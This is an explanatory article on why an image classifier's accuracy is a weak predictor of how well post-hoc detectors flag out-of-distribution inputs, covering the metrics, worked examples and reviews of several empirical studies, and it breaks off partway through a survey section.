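# Why a vision model's classification accuracy is a weak guide to how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs

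## What accuracy and false-positive rate each measure

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Developers usually choose one by its accuracy, the share of test images whose top-scoring class is correct, measured on images from the same source as the training data. In use, the classifier will also receive pictures that belong to none of its classes, and without an extra check it will label those too. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying such pictures so that the system can withhold a label or pass them to a person. Researchers often report performance on this task as a false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar pictures that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

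A model that classifies images more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, as a popular pair of models shows. Torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch machine-learning framework, offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Both were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists an accuracy of 76.13% for the older set (v1) and 80.86% for the newer set (v2), which users get when they ask for the "best available" weights. The extra accuracy came from a new training recipe, described in PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives*. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* that a standard detector accepts far more unfamiliar images when it runs on v2 than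 on v1.

To see how that can happen, it helps to be exact about what each number measures.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

An in-distribution (ID) image comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of the model's classes. Here, an out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one whose true class is not among the model's classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, gives the example of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, an image of an apple or a mountain is OOD, but a blurry photograph of a bird is not, because bird is one of the ten classes.

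A deployed system must therefore decide whether an image belongs to any known class and, if it does, name the class. Accuracy measures only the second step, and only on images that belong to a known class.

### From pixels to a decision

Take a single photograph x and a network with C classes. Every layer except the last works to turn x into a list of numbers, the feature vector f, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50. The last layer multiplies f by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b:

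v = Wf + b

The result v has one entry per class. These raw class scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(vⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ)

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. It also has the largest probability, since softmax keeps the order of the logits.

Detection also requires a score S(x) and a threshold λ. The detector accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute S from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Four post-hoc detectors are common in the literature.

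The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

S(x) = maxⱼ pⱼ

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier's top probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. But they also found that OOD images tend to get lower top probabilities than ID images, so a threshold can still separate many of them.

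MSP runs into trouble when a model has many similar classes. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a dog, but two breeds fit it equally well and both get a logit of 12. The probability splits between them and MSP drops to about 0.5, although the picture is entirely familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, identified this problem on ImageNet and proposed using the largest logit directly, which in the dog example stays at 12. This is the max-logit score (MLS):

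S(x) = maxⱼ vⱼ

The energy score replaces the maximum with a smooth version of it. In the form that Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used, with their temperature parameter set to one, it is

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The energy score is the negative of what physicists call the energy, so a higher score still means a more familiar input. It always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log C. The logarithm of MSP equals the max-logit score minus the energy score. MSP therefore measures how far the top logit stands above the others and discards their overall level. Liu and colleagues illustrate this loss by using one CIFAR-10 network to score a CIFAR-10 image and an OOD photograph of a house number. The top probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

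The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) ignores the logits altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector to length one, z = f/‖f‖, and do the same for every training image. They then measure the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image:

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Because of the minus sign, a closer neighbour gives a higher score. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. KNN is a feature-based detector because it works on the network's internal representation, without using the last layer.

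### AUROC and FPR95

A developer sets the threshold λ using only ID images, placing it at the fifth percentile of their scores so that 95% of them pass. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better. An accepted OOD image counts as a false positive because ID is the "positive" class.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

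In an invented example, the max-logit scores of ID images are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and those of OOD images are normally distributed with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. The threshold for FPR95 is the fifth percentile of the ID scores, which lies 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at 10 − 1.645 × 2 = 6.71. This is 0.355 standard deviations above the OOD mean, so about 36% of OOD images score higher than the threshold, and FPR95 is about 36%. AUROC for the same scores is 92%, which makes detection look better than FPR95 does.

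The first row below is this example. The other rows change one quantity at a time.

| ID scores (mean, s.d.) | OOD scores (mean, s.d.) | Threshold | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 6, 2 | 6.71 | 36% | 92% |
| 10, 2 | 4, 2 | 6.71 | 9% | 98% |
| 10, 2 | 8, 2 | 6.71 | 74% | 76% |
| 10, 3 | 6, 2 | 5.07 | 68% | 87% |

The last row has the same OOD scores and the same average ID score as the first, but its ID scores are more spread out. This lowers their fifth percentile from 6.71 to 5.07 and nearly doubles FPR95. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images because they set the threshold for accepting an image as ID.

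Some papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, reverse the convention and define OOD as the positive class. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, this swap does not change AUROC if the scores also change sign. FPR95 can change a lot, because read literally it becomes the share of ID images wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. For the last row of the table, it is 41% instead of 68%. The two versions agree in the first three rows only because both groups have the same spread. A difference in FPR95 between papers may therefore reflect which class each paper defines as positive.

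FPR95 also doesn't measure the share of accepted images that are OOD, which is often what an operator cares about. That share depends on how common OOD images are, which *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) treats as unknown at deployment. With an FPR95 of 36%, about 0.4% of accepted images are OOD if 1% of incoming images are OOD, and about 28% if half are.

### Why accuracy cannot fix the false-positive rate

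Accuracy depends only on whether the largest logit for each ID test image belongs to the right class, not on how large that logit is.

Multiplying all of an image's logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. A trained classifier's predictions and accuracy therefore stay the same, even if the number differs between images, but the detection scores can end up in almost any order. For example, if an ID image has logits (10, 4, 1) and an OOD image has logits (6, 3, 1), the max-logit scores are 10 and 6 and the MSP scores are 0.997 and 0.95, so both detectors rank the ID image higher. Multiplying the ID image's logits by 0.4 gives (4, 1.6, 0.4). Its predicted class is unchanged, but its max-logit score falls to 4 and its MSP score to 0.89, so both detectors now wrongly rank the OOD image higher.

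A drop in logits makes the max-logit score worse at detection only if it affects ID and OOD images unevenly. If every image's logits shrink by the same factor, the max-logit ranking stays the same. Xiong and colleagues similarly point out that lowering all logits by a constant doesn't change detection.

Rescaling logits cannot affect KNN, which does not use them, but a similar argument applies to the features one layer earlier. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. Two networks could agree on every prediction but differ along those directions, with quite different distances between images.

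Accuracy is calculated only on ID images. If two classifiers produced identical outputs on every ID image but different outputs on all other images, they would have the same accuracy and the same threshold, yet one could have an FPR95 of 0% and the other 100%.

Accuracy can also change while FPR95 stays the same. Shuffling the class names attached to a good classifier's outputs, so that "airplane" becomes "bird" and so on, makes accuracy fall sharply. It doesn't change the largest logit, the top probability, the energy or the neighbour distances, so FPR95 doesn't change either.

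On a fixed network, detection performance can vary widely with the choice of detector. Liu and colleagues ran MSP and the energy score on one CIFAR-10 network and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. FPR95 was 51% with MSP and 33% with energy, although the network's weights, and therefore its accuracy, were the same. Zhang and colleagues tested many post-hoc detectors on the v1 ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.18%. On their easier group of OOD datasets, AUROC ranged from 54% to 96%. A model's accuracy therefore cannot predict its detection performance unless the detector, at least, is specified.

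The constructions show that no mathematical law links accuracy to detection performance. They don't show that the two are unrelated in practice, because training does not assign arbitrary factors to images or shuffle class names. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two are correlated in the models people actually train.

### Why people expected the two to agree

It was reasonable to expect more accurate classifiers to be better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and several surveys of trained models did report a correlation. Krumpl and colleagues say it is widely believed that training a more accurate classifier automatically improves detection. Xiong and colleagues explain the intuition that moving the known classes further apart from one another should also move them away from everything else.

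The standard training loss gives some reason to expect that a network that has learned its classes thoroughly will respond more strongly to them than to anything else. Liu and colleagues use the loss's gradient to show that, for each training image, a training step raises the logit of the correct class in proportion to the probability the network still gives to the other classes, and lowers the other logits. Overall, this raises the energy score of ID images. Training does not apply these steps to images of unknown things.

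Early results also fitted the belief that more accurate models detect OOD inputs better. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one network on CIFAR-10, with a 5% error rate, and another on CIFAR-100, with a 21% error rate, and tested MSP with photographs of scenes as the OOD images. AUROC was 95% for the first network and 91% for the second. This is weak evidence, because the networks had different classes to learn, and the harder task could have lowered both accuracy and AUROC without either causing the other. Still, Zhang and colleagues initially expected two vision transformers to detect OOD images better than a ResNet-50 because the transformers were about five points more accurate, but they saw no clear advantage.

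The intuition is weak because a network can separate the known classes from one another without separating them from everything else. Suppose a network learns to tell zebras from horses by their stripes. Stripes separate those two classes very well, but a striped shirt may well get a large zebra logit too. The training loss has no term that penalises the network for relying on features that unknown objects can also have.

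### Accuracy on shifted images is a different question

People also trust accuracy because of a well-known result about OOD generalisation, which is different from OOD detection. OOD generalisation is the ability to classify images of the known classes correctly when their source or appearance has changed, such as photographs from a new hospital or of the same objects in fog. Every such image still belongs to one of the model's known classes.

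Accuracy on an ordinary test set is often an excellent guide to accuracy on a shifted one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on ordinary and shifted test sets and plotted one against the other. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch the ranges near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line for many shifts. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a second test set that other researchers built by following the original procedure, the fit had an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit). The pattern held across architectures, training lengths and amounts of training data.

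Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict even accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test tumour detection, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new one. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images lowered the R² between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones to 0.44.

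Both axes of Miller and colleagues' plots are accuracies, but people sometimes apply the strong result to detection, an easy mistake because the paper also calls its shifted images "out-of-distribution". Multiplying each image's logits by its own positive factor would leave every accuracy unchanged, yet it could raise or lower FPR95 almost at will. The two tasks can even call for opposite responses to the same image. A model that generalises well should label a foggy photograph of a truck, while a detector that reacts to anything unusual will reject it. When a paper reports "OOD performance", it usually means generalisation if the metric is accuracy and detection if the metric is AUROC or FPR95.

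## How classification mistakes lower detection scores

Accuracy is one factor in detection performance because many detectors give low scores to images the classifier gets wrong. A photograph of a beagle is still ID if the network labels it a basset hound, so a perfect OOD detector would accept it. A more accurate model has fewer of these low-scoring ID images, which can improve its detection results even if it responds to unfamiliar objects just as a less accurate model does.

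### Why mistakes get low scores

Failure detection is the task of telling the ID images a model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline for both this task and OOD detection. MSP suits failure detection because ambiguous images, such as the dog that fits two breeds equally well, tend to produce both low top probabilities and wrong answers. But an unfamiliar object can also produce a low top probability, and we can't tell from that number alone whether an image is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

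In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty wrongly equate high uncertainty with being out-of-distribution (OOD). The overlap in uncertainty between misclassified and OOD inputs is easy to miss because researchers mostly evaluate misclassification detection and OOD detection separately, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out.

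Failure detection should reject misclassified images, while OOD detection should accept them. One score could still serve both tasks if it ranked correctly classified images highest, misclassified images next and OOD images lowest, with a different threshold for each task. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, found that MSP falls well short of this. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, as the OOD data. MSP separated correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 84.69% and from misclassified images with an AUROC of 85.68%. Its AUROC for separating misclassified images from OOD images was 50.64%, barely better than chance.

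### What one more point of accuracy is worth

AUROC compares a random ID image with a random OOD one. If the model's accuracy is a, the ID image is a correctly classified one with probability a and a mistake with probability 1 − a. Overall AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct vs OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect vs OOD)

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) derive this exact formula from the law of total probability in *ImageNet-OOD*. For the CIFAR-100 network of Cen and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 73.28%, the formula gives 0.7328 × 84.69 + 0.2672 × 50.64 = 75.59, the overall AUROC they report.

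Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, differing only in how they were trained, and found that MSP had an average AUROC of 90.72% on correctly classified images and 67.70% on misclassified ones. Given this 23-point gap, each additional point of accuracy adds about 0.23 points of AUROC if nothing else changes. Moving from v1 to v2 of the torchvision ResNet-50 raises accuracy by 4.73 points, which would add about 1.1 points of AUROC. Even raising accuracy from 76% to 100% would add only about 5.5 points this way.

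The condition "if nothing else changes" matters because the formula is an identity and does not describe cause and effect. Shuffling the class names makes accuracy collapse but leaves overall AUROC unchanged. The formula still holds because nearly all ID images move into the incorrect group and keep their high scores. A real change of training recipe can also move both conditional AUROCs by far more than a point or two.

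### Mistakes and the 95% threshold

Mistakes affect FPR95 by pulling the threshold down. Out of 100 ID images, a model with 76% accuracy gets 24 wrong. The threshold must let 95 of the 100 pass, so even if all 76 correct images pass, at least 19 of the 24 mistakes must pass too. That is 79% of them. For any accuracy a below 95%, the detector must accept at least this share of the mistakes:

(0.95 − a) / (1 − a)

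If a detector's scores for misclassified images follow the same distribution as its scores for OOD images, it accepts the same share of each. If the classifier is 76% accurate, the detector's FPR95 is then at least 79%, however well it separates correctly classified images from OOD ones.

The table below extends the earlier invented example. Scores have a mean of 10 for correctly classified images and 6 for both misclassified and OOD images, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Only the accuracy changes from row to row.

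| Accuracy | Minimum share of mistakes accepted | Threshold | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 3.69 | 88% | 75% |
| 76% | 79% | 4.33 | 80% | 82% |
| 81% | 74% | 4.64 | 75% | 84% |
| 95% | 0% | 6.09 | 48% | 90% |
| 100% | no mistakes | 6.71 | 36% | 92% |

Raising accuracy from 76% to 81% lowers FPR95 by about five points and raises AUROC by about two, even though the detector gives OOD images the same scores as before. FPR95 has no simple formula like the one for AUROC, because how far the threshold moves depends on the shape of the score distributions.

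Real detectors can do much better than this example. Krumpl and colleagues report an FPR95 of 30.62% for the max-logit score on a ResNet-50 with the original training recipe, using nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD images. The model's accuracy was 76.19%, so the threshold that let through 31% of the OOD images also let through at least 79% of the model's mistakes. The largest logit therefore clearly separates many mistakes from these OOD images.

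### An experiment with wrong labels

In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund ran a large-scale study of how classification mistakes affect detection. They trained classifiers on data with wrong labels, which lowers accuracy, and measured how well post-hoc detectors worked with those classifiers.

The researchers trained models on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites in 14 classes. They used CIFAR-100 with either its 100 classes or 20 broader ones, which made four datasets in total, each with a clean set of labels. They also used six sets of labels with real errors, in which between 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong. Crowd workers made the errors in the CIFAR sets. For each of the six, the researchers made two synthetic versions with the same overall error rate. One spread the errors uniformly at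 random, and the other reproduced how often people confused each pair of classes.

This gave 22 sets of labels. The team trained three small architectures (a convolutional ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer) on each set, from three random starting points. They saved every network twice, once at its best validation accuracy and once at the end of training, which made 396 classifiers. They then ran 20 detectors on each classifier with seven OOD datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite images and food, and took the median AUROC over the seven. All test labels were clean.

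Even a small share of wrong labels made detection worse. With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all models and detectors fell by more than five points. With 40% wrong, MSP's AUROC on its best network fell from 91% to 82%, while GRAM's on its best network fell from 94% to 89%. GRAM is a detector that compares correlations between features at many depths of the network with the range seen in training.

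The team then computed the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC for each detector. This correlation measures how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier layers. AUROC changed least with accuracy for GRAM and a Mahalanobis ensemble, the only two methods that combine features from several depths.

To explain the pattern, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues split the ID test images by whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. Detectors whose AUROC fell predictably as accuracy fell were good at distinguishing correctly classified images from OOD images, but bad at distinguishing misclassified ones. MSP's median AUROC for misclassified images against OOD images was about 0.5, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. For every detector, this AUROC was at most weakly correlated with accuracy (below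 0.2). More accurate classifiers therefore made fewer mistakes, but the detectors were hardly any better at telling the remaining mistakes from OOD images.

Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 0.6 on mistakes, and none of the others exceeded 0.55. All four use the network's internal features: GRAM, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, the ensemble version of that distance, and ViM, which combines features with logits. Even these were unreliable. GRAM and the Mahalanobis ensemble worked best on the ResNet-18 and often did worse than chance on the other two architectures.

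In the experiment, different kinds of label error led to similar classification accuracy at a given error rate, but uniform errors hurt detection most and real human errors hurt it least for most methods. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, MSP's best AUROC was 71% with human errors and 67% with uniform ones. The researchers explain that human errors cluster in certain classes and kinds of image, so the network can stay confident about the rest, while errors spread at random lower its confidence everywhere.

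Small images and networks trained from scratch are a limited test, so the team also fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. They used half of the classes in a set of bird species or aircraft models for training and images from the other half as OOD inputs. All 20 detectors again did poorly at separating misclassified images from OOD images, and adding wrong labels pushed the AUROC towards 50%.

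### Detectors that depend less on correct answers

Krumpl and colleagues repeated the split on their 56 ImageNet models and found that the gap between correctly classified and misclassified images varied greatly by detector. The table gives averages over the models and four groups of OOD images. Its last column follows from the formula above.

| Detector | Correct vs OOD | Incorrect vs OOD | Correct vs incorrect | AUROC gained per point of accuracy |
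|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% | 0.23 |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% | 0.05 |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% | 0.00 |

MSP is the best of the three methods on correctly classified images, but it loses its entire lead on misclassified ones. GRAM is useless for failure detection because its scores are no lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. For the same reason, reducing classification mistakes alone does not improve GRAM's out-of-distribution detection.

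Cen and colleagues offer a reason why features can help. In their CIFAR-100 network, the features of misclassified images resembled those of correctly classified images more than those of OOD images, even though their MSP scores were closer to those of OOD images. They conclude that the problem lies in how the score is computed, since the features still contain the information needed to separate mistakes from OOD images. But using features doesn't guarantee good separation. In the label-noise experiment, KNN's median AUROC on mistakes was at most 0.55, far below the 84% in the table.

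Even a small change to the score can shift the balance. On average over 13 ImageNet networks, Yang and colleagues found that the max-logit score beat MSP by 0.7 points of AUROC at separating ID images from their new OOD set, which resembles ImageNet closely. When the goal was to accept only correctly classified images and reject everything else, it lost by 2.8 points. Their breakdown shows why:

| Detector | Correct vs OOD | Incorrect vs OOD | Correct vs incorrect |
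|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Max-logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

The max-logit score does slightly worse than MSP on correctly classified images, and its whole advantage comes from giving misclassified images higher scores. At 76% accuracy, it loses about 0.5 points of overall AUROC on the correct images and gains about 1.7 on the mistakes. If the average loss per correct image and gain per mistake stayed the same, MSP would be the better OOD detector for any model with accuracy above about 92%, because there would be too few mistakes for the gain to offset the loss.

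Cen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they divided a pretrained network's logits by 20 before applying softmax. OOD detection improved from 85.93% to 91.07%, while failure detection fell from 89.58% to 84.99%. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did poorly at failure detection. Whether a deployed system should also reject its own likely mistakes is a separate decision.

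### Why the two large studies disagree

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and detection for MSP and several other detectors. Krumpl and colleagues found a weak or statistically insignificant correlation for each detector in the 56 ImageNet models, whether they used all ID images, only those classified correctly or only those misclassified.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much accuracy varied. In the label-noise experiment, it ranged from about 20% to above 80%. If the gap between correct images and mistakes is 34 points, as Cen and colleagues measured for MSP on CIFAR-100, a 60-point range in accuracy moves AUROC by about 20 points, which is easy to see. In the ImageNet study, 48 of the 56 models had accuracies between 70% and 81%. With MSP's average gap of 23 points, this range accounts for only about 2.5 points of AUROC. The training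 recipes had much larger effects of their own. Averaged over all 21 detectors, AUROC among those 48 models ranged from 74% to 90%.

The label-noise study also varied the dataset and the architecture, and Krumpl and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of training. For most detectors, accuracy predicted AUROC better among the study's networks trained on clean labels than among those trained on noisy ones, so label noise cannot be the whole source of the correlation. The clean-label networks were trained on four datasets of different difficulty. MSP's best AUROC was 91% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-100, where classification is also harder. Comparing networks across datasets can therefore show a correlation between accuracy and AUROC even if accuracy has no effect within any one dataset.

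The studies' results also differ on how badly detectors handle mistakes. For the ResNet-50 with the original recipe, all 21 detectors separated mistakes from OOD images significantly better than chance, so they were doing more than failure detection. The choice of OOD images may explain part of the difference between studies. Krumpl and colleagues averaged over sets that included digits and artificial test patterns, and MSP reached 67.70% on mistakes, compared with 54.7% on the closely matched images of Yang and colleagues. The models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

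For models trained with mixup or CutMix, two techniques that combine pairs of training images, every detector did about equally well on images the model classified correctly and those it misclassified. Making fewer mistakes would therefore barely raise these models' AUROC.

### How much of a correlation comes from mistakes

The formula can also split an observed improvement into the part due to fewer mistakes and the part due to better separation. Cen and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100 in three ways and measured MSP each time. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

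| Training | Accuracy | All ID vs OOD | Correct vs OOD | Incorrect vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, no augmentation | 59.41% | 68.64% | 81.65% | 49.6% |
| 100 epochs, augmentation | 68.83% | 73.71% | 84.18% | 50.6% |
| 300 epochs, augmentation | 73.28% | 75.59% | 84.69% | 50.6% |

Augmentation and longer training raised accuracy by 14 points and overall AUROC by 7. In the first model, AUROC was 32 points higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. At that gap, the reduction in mistakes accounts for about 4.4 of the 7 points. Most of the rest came from better separation of correctly classified images from OOD ones. Misclassified images were separated from OOD ones no better than chance throughout.

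In this case, nearly two thirds of the improvement came from having fewer familiar images that scored like unfamiliar ones. An operator still benefits, because they can set a higher threshold. But for any detector that scores mistakes lower than correct answers, part of a positive correlation between accuracy and AUROC will come from fewer mistakes on familiar images. That part is not evidence that more accurate networks respond differently to unfamiliar objects.

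## Surveys of many architectures, and where a correlation appears

A more accurate network could be a better detector for reasons other than making fewer mistakes. Much of the belief in a general link comes from two surveys that compared many networks and found a clear correlation. The earlier one, *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), studied open-set recognition, another name for detecting images that belong to none of the training classes. It points out that the opposite result was plausible, because a stronger classifier might fit its features so closely to the known classes that it is worse at detecting unknown ones.

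### Small benchmarks

The team began with six established benchmarks. For MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, they trained on six of the ten classes and held back the other four as unknown. In two other tests, they trained on four CIFAR-10 classes and used 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown. For the hardest test, they trained on 20 TinyImageNet classes and used the remaining 180 as unknown.

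On five splits of each benchmark, they trained a small convolutional network in three ways: ordinary training with MSP as the detector, and two versions of ARPL. ARPL is a specialised method that learns, for each class, a point in feature space representing everything outside that class, and scores an image by its distance from these points. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the results lie on a rising straight line.

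Like the label-noise study, that number pools datasets of very different difficulty, from digits to TinyImageNet, which inflates the correlation. A second experiment avoids this problem. The team kept to TinyImageNet and improved the training step by step, with the max-logit score as the detector:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple cropping | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
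| Stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Across all the variants Vaze and colleagues tried, the correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.93. This is probably the best evidence in the literature that accuracy predicts detection, because they tuned the augmentation and label smoothing only for accuracy on known classes, and detection also improved.

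Some of the gain comes from fewer classification mistakes. For MSP on CIFAR-100, Cen and colleagues measured an AUROC gap of 32 to 34 points between correctly classified and misclassified images. With a gap that size, a 20-point rise in accuracy would by itself add 6 or 7 points of AUROC, about half of the 13-point difference between the first and fifth rows. The gap is usually smaller for the max-logit score, so the true share is probably lower.

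The gain in AUROC per point of accuracy also depended on how the accuracy was improved. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100, with a better schedule, added 0.4 points of AUROC per point of accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly uncertain targets, added 2.7. On the other five benchmarks, the same tuning procedure selected no label smoothing.

### Closing the gap to specialised methods

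If higher accuracy improves detection, researchers may not need specialised methods. Vaze and colleagues tested this by applying their improved training to plain classifiers and to ARPL+CS, the stronger version of ARPL that also generates artificial "unknown" examples during training. The last column shows the mean over the six benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | TinyImageNet AUROC | Mean AUROC |
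|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, as earlier papers reported it | 67.7% | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| MSP, better training | 90.1% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Max-logit, better training | 93.6% | 83.0% | 94.6% |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 91.0% | 78.2% | 93.0% |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9% | 82.5% | 94.5% |

Better training alone brought MSP almost level with the published ARPL+CS results. Switching to the max-logit score closed the rest of the gap, and giving ARPL+CS the same improved training did not reopen it. Part of the original gap arose because earlier papers quoted MSP figures from networks trained for only 30 epochs, which made the specialised methods look better than they were.

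In the paper's subtitle, the team ask whether a good classifier is all you need, and they conclude that they lack the evidence to say no. The table supports this conclusion about specialised methods well, but it does not follow that the more accurate of two well-trained classifiers will be the better detector.

### Two explanations of the link

Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the correlation, based on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its top probability is 70%. With unlimited data, a network that minimises the standard training loss becomes perfectly calibrated, so a network with a lower test error should be closer to that ideal. It should then have low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, including on unknown objects, which it always misclassifies.

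The last step is the weak one, because calibration concerns only images from the training distribution. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on those images and still give every unknown object a top probability of 99%.

Their other explanation comes from watching a network train on six CIFAR-10 classes. At first, known and unknown images had feature vectors of similar length, but during training the vectors of known images grew much longer. The network can lower its loss by lengthening the features of images it classifies confidently, because this raises the correct logit. For hard images, long features risk a large logit for the wrong class, so shorter features tend to give a lower loss. If the network treats unknown objects like hard images, they will get small logits, and better training should widen the gap between known and unknown images. Whether it does so depends on which features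 it has learned. For example, a network that recognises zebras by their stripes may not treat a striped shirt as a hard image.

### Five families of ImageNet models

The team next tested ready-made ImageNet networks from five families: the convolutional VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, the vision transformer ViT, and MLP-Mixer. They took unknown classes from a larger version of ImageNet with about 11,000 categories. For each of these classes, they added up its distances to the 1,000 known classes along ImageNet's tree of concepts, then chose 1,000 distant classes as an easy set and 1,000 close ones as a hard set.

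The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard set. Within the ResNet family, it was 1.00 and 0.99 respectively. ViT didn't follow the trend on either set, but it had been pretrained on images from the classes that were meant to be unknown.

The near-perfect correlation among ResNets does not separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. These networks differ mainly in depth, and greater depth could improve both classification and out-of-distribution detection.

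### A benchmark of 525 classifiers

The second survey was far larger. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, evaluated 525 ready-trained ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, another model library, mostly with MSP. They wanted to avoid a fixed set of OOD images, since a set that is hard for one network may be easy for others. ImageNet-O, which its creators built from a ResNet-50's failures, is their example. Instead they built a separate test for each model:

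1. They started from ImageNet-21k, which has about 20,000 classes beyond the usual 1,000, and removed any class that overlapped with a known one. "Bear" had to go because "brown bear" is a known class, and "pool table" because pictures of it usually contain a pool ball.
2. They kept classes with at least 200 images and set aside 150 images per class for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
3. They ran the model on the 150 images and averaged its top probability. A high average means the model confidently takes that class for something it knows, which makes the class hard to detect.
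4. They sorted the classes by this average and slid a window of 1,000 classes along the list, so that each position of the window gave a slightly harder group.
5. They picked eleven groups at equal steps along the list, from the easiest (severity level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10).
6. At each level they computed the AUROC between ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and the 50,000 test images of that group.

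The difficulty of an OOD class varied greatly between models. Most OOD classes fell at each of the eleven difficulty levels for at least one model. A few were hard for nearly all models. For example, every model labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly pictures as monarchs, a species that viceroys closely resemble.

### Accuracy against ranking ability

Accuracy predicted detection better than any other factor Galil and colleagues examined, including the number of parameters and the size of the input image. Its Spearman correlation with AUROC averaged over the levels was 0.65. The trend also held within most architecture families. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), an earlier version of the study, lists only NesT and Twins as exceptions.

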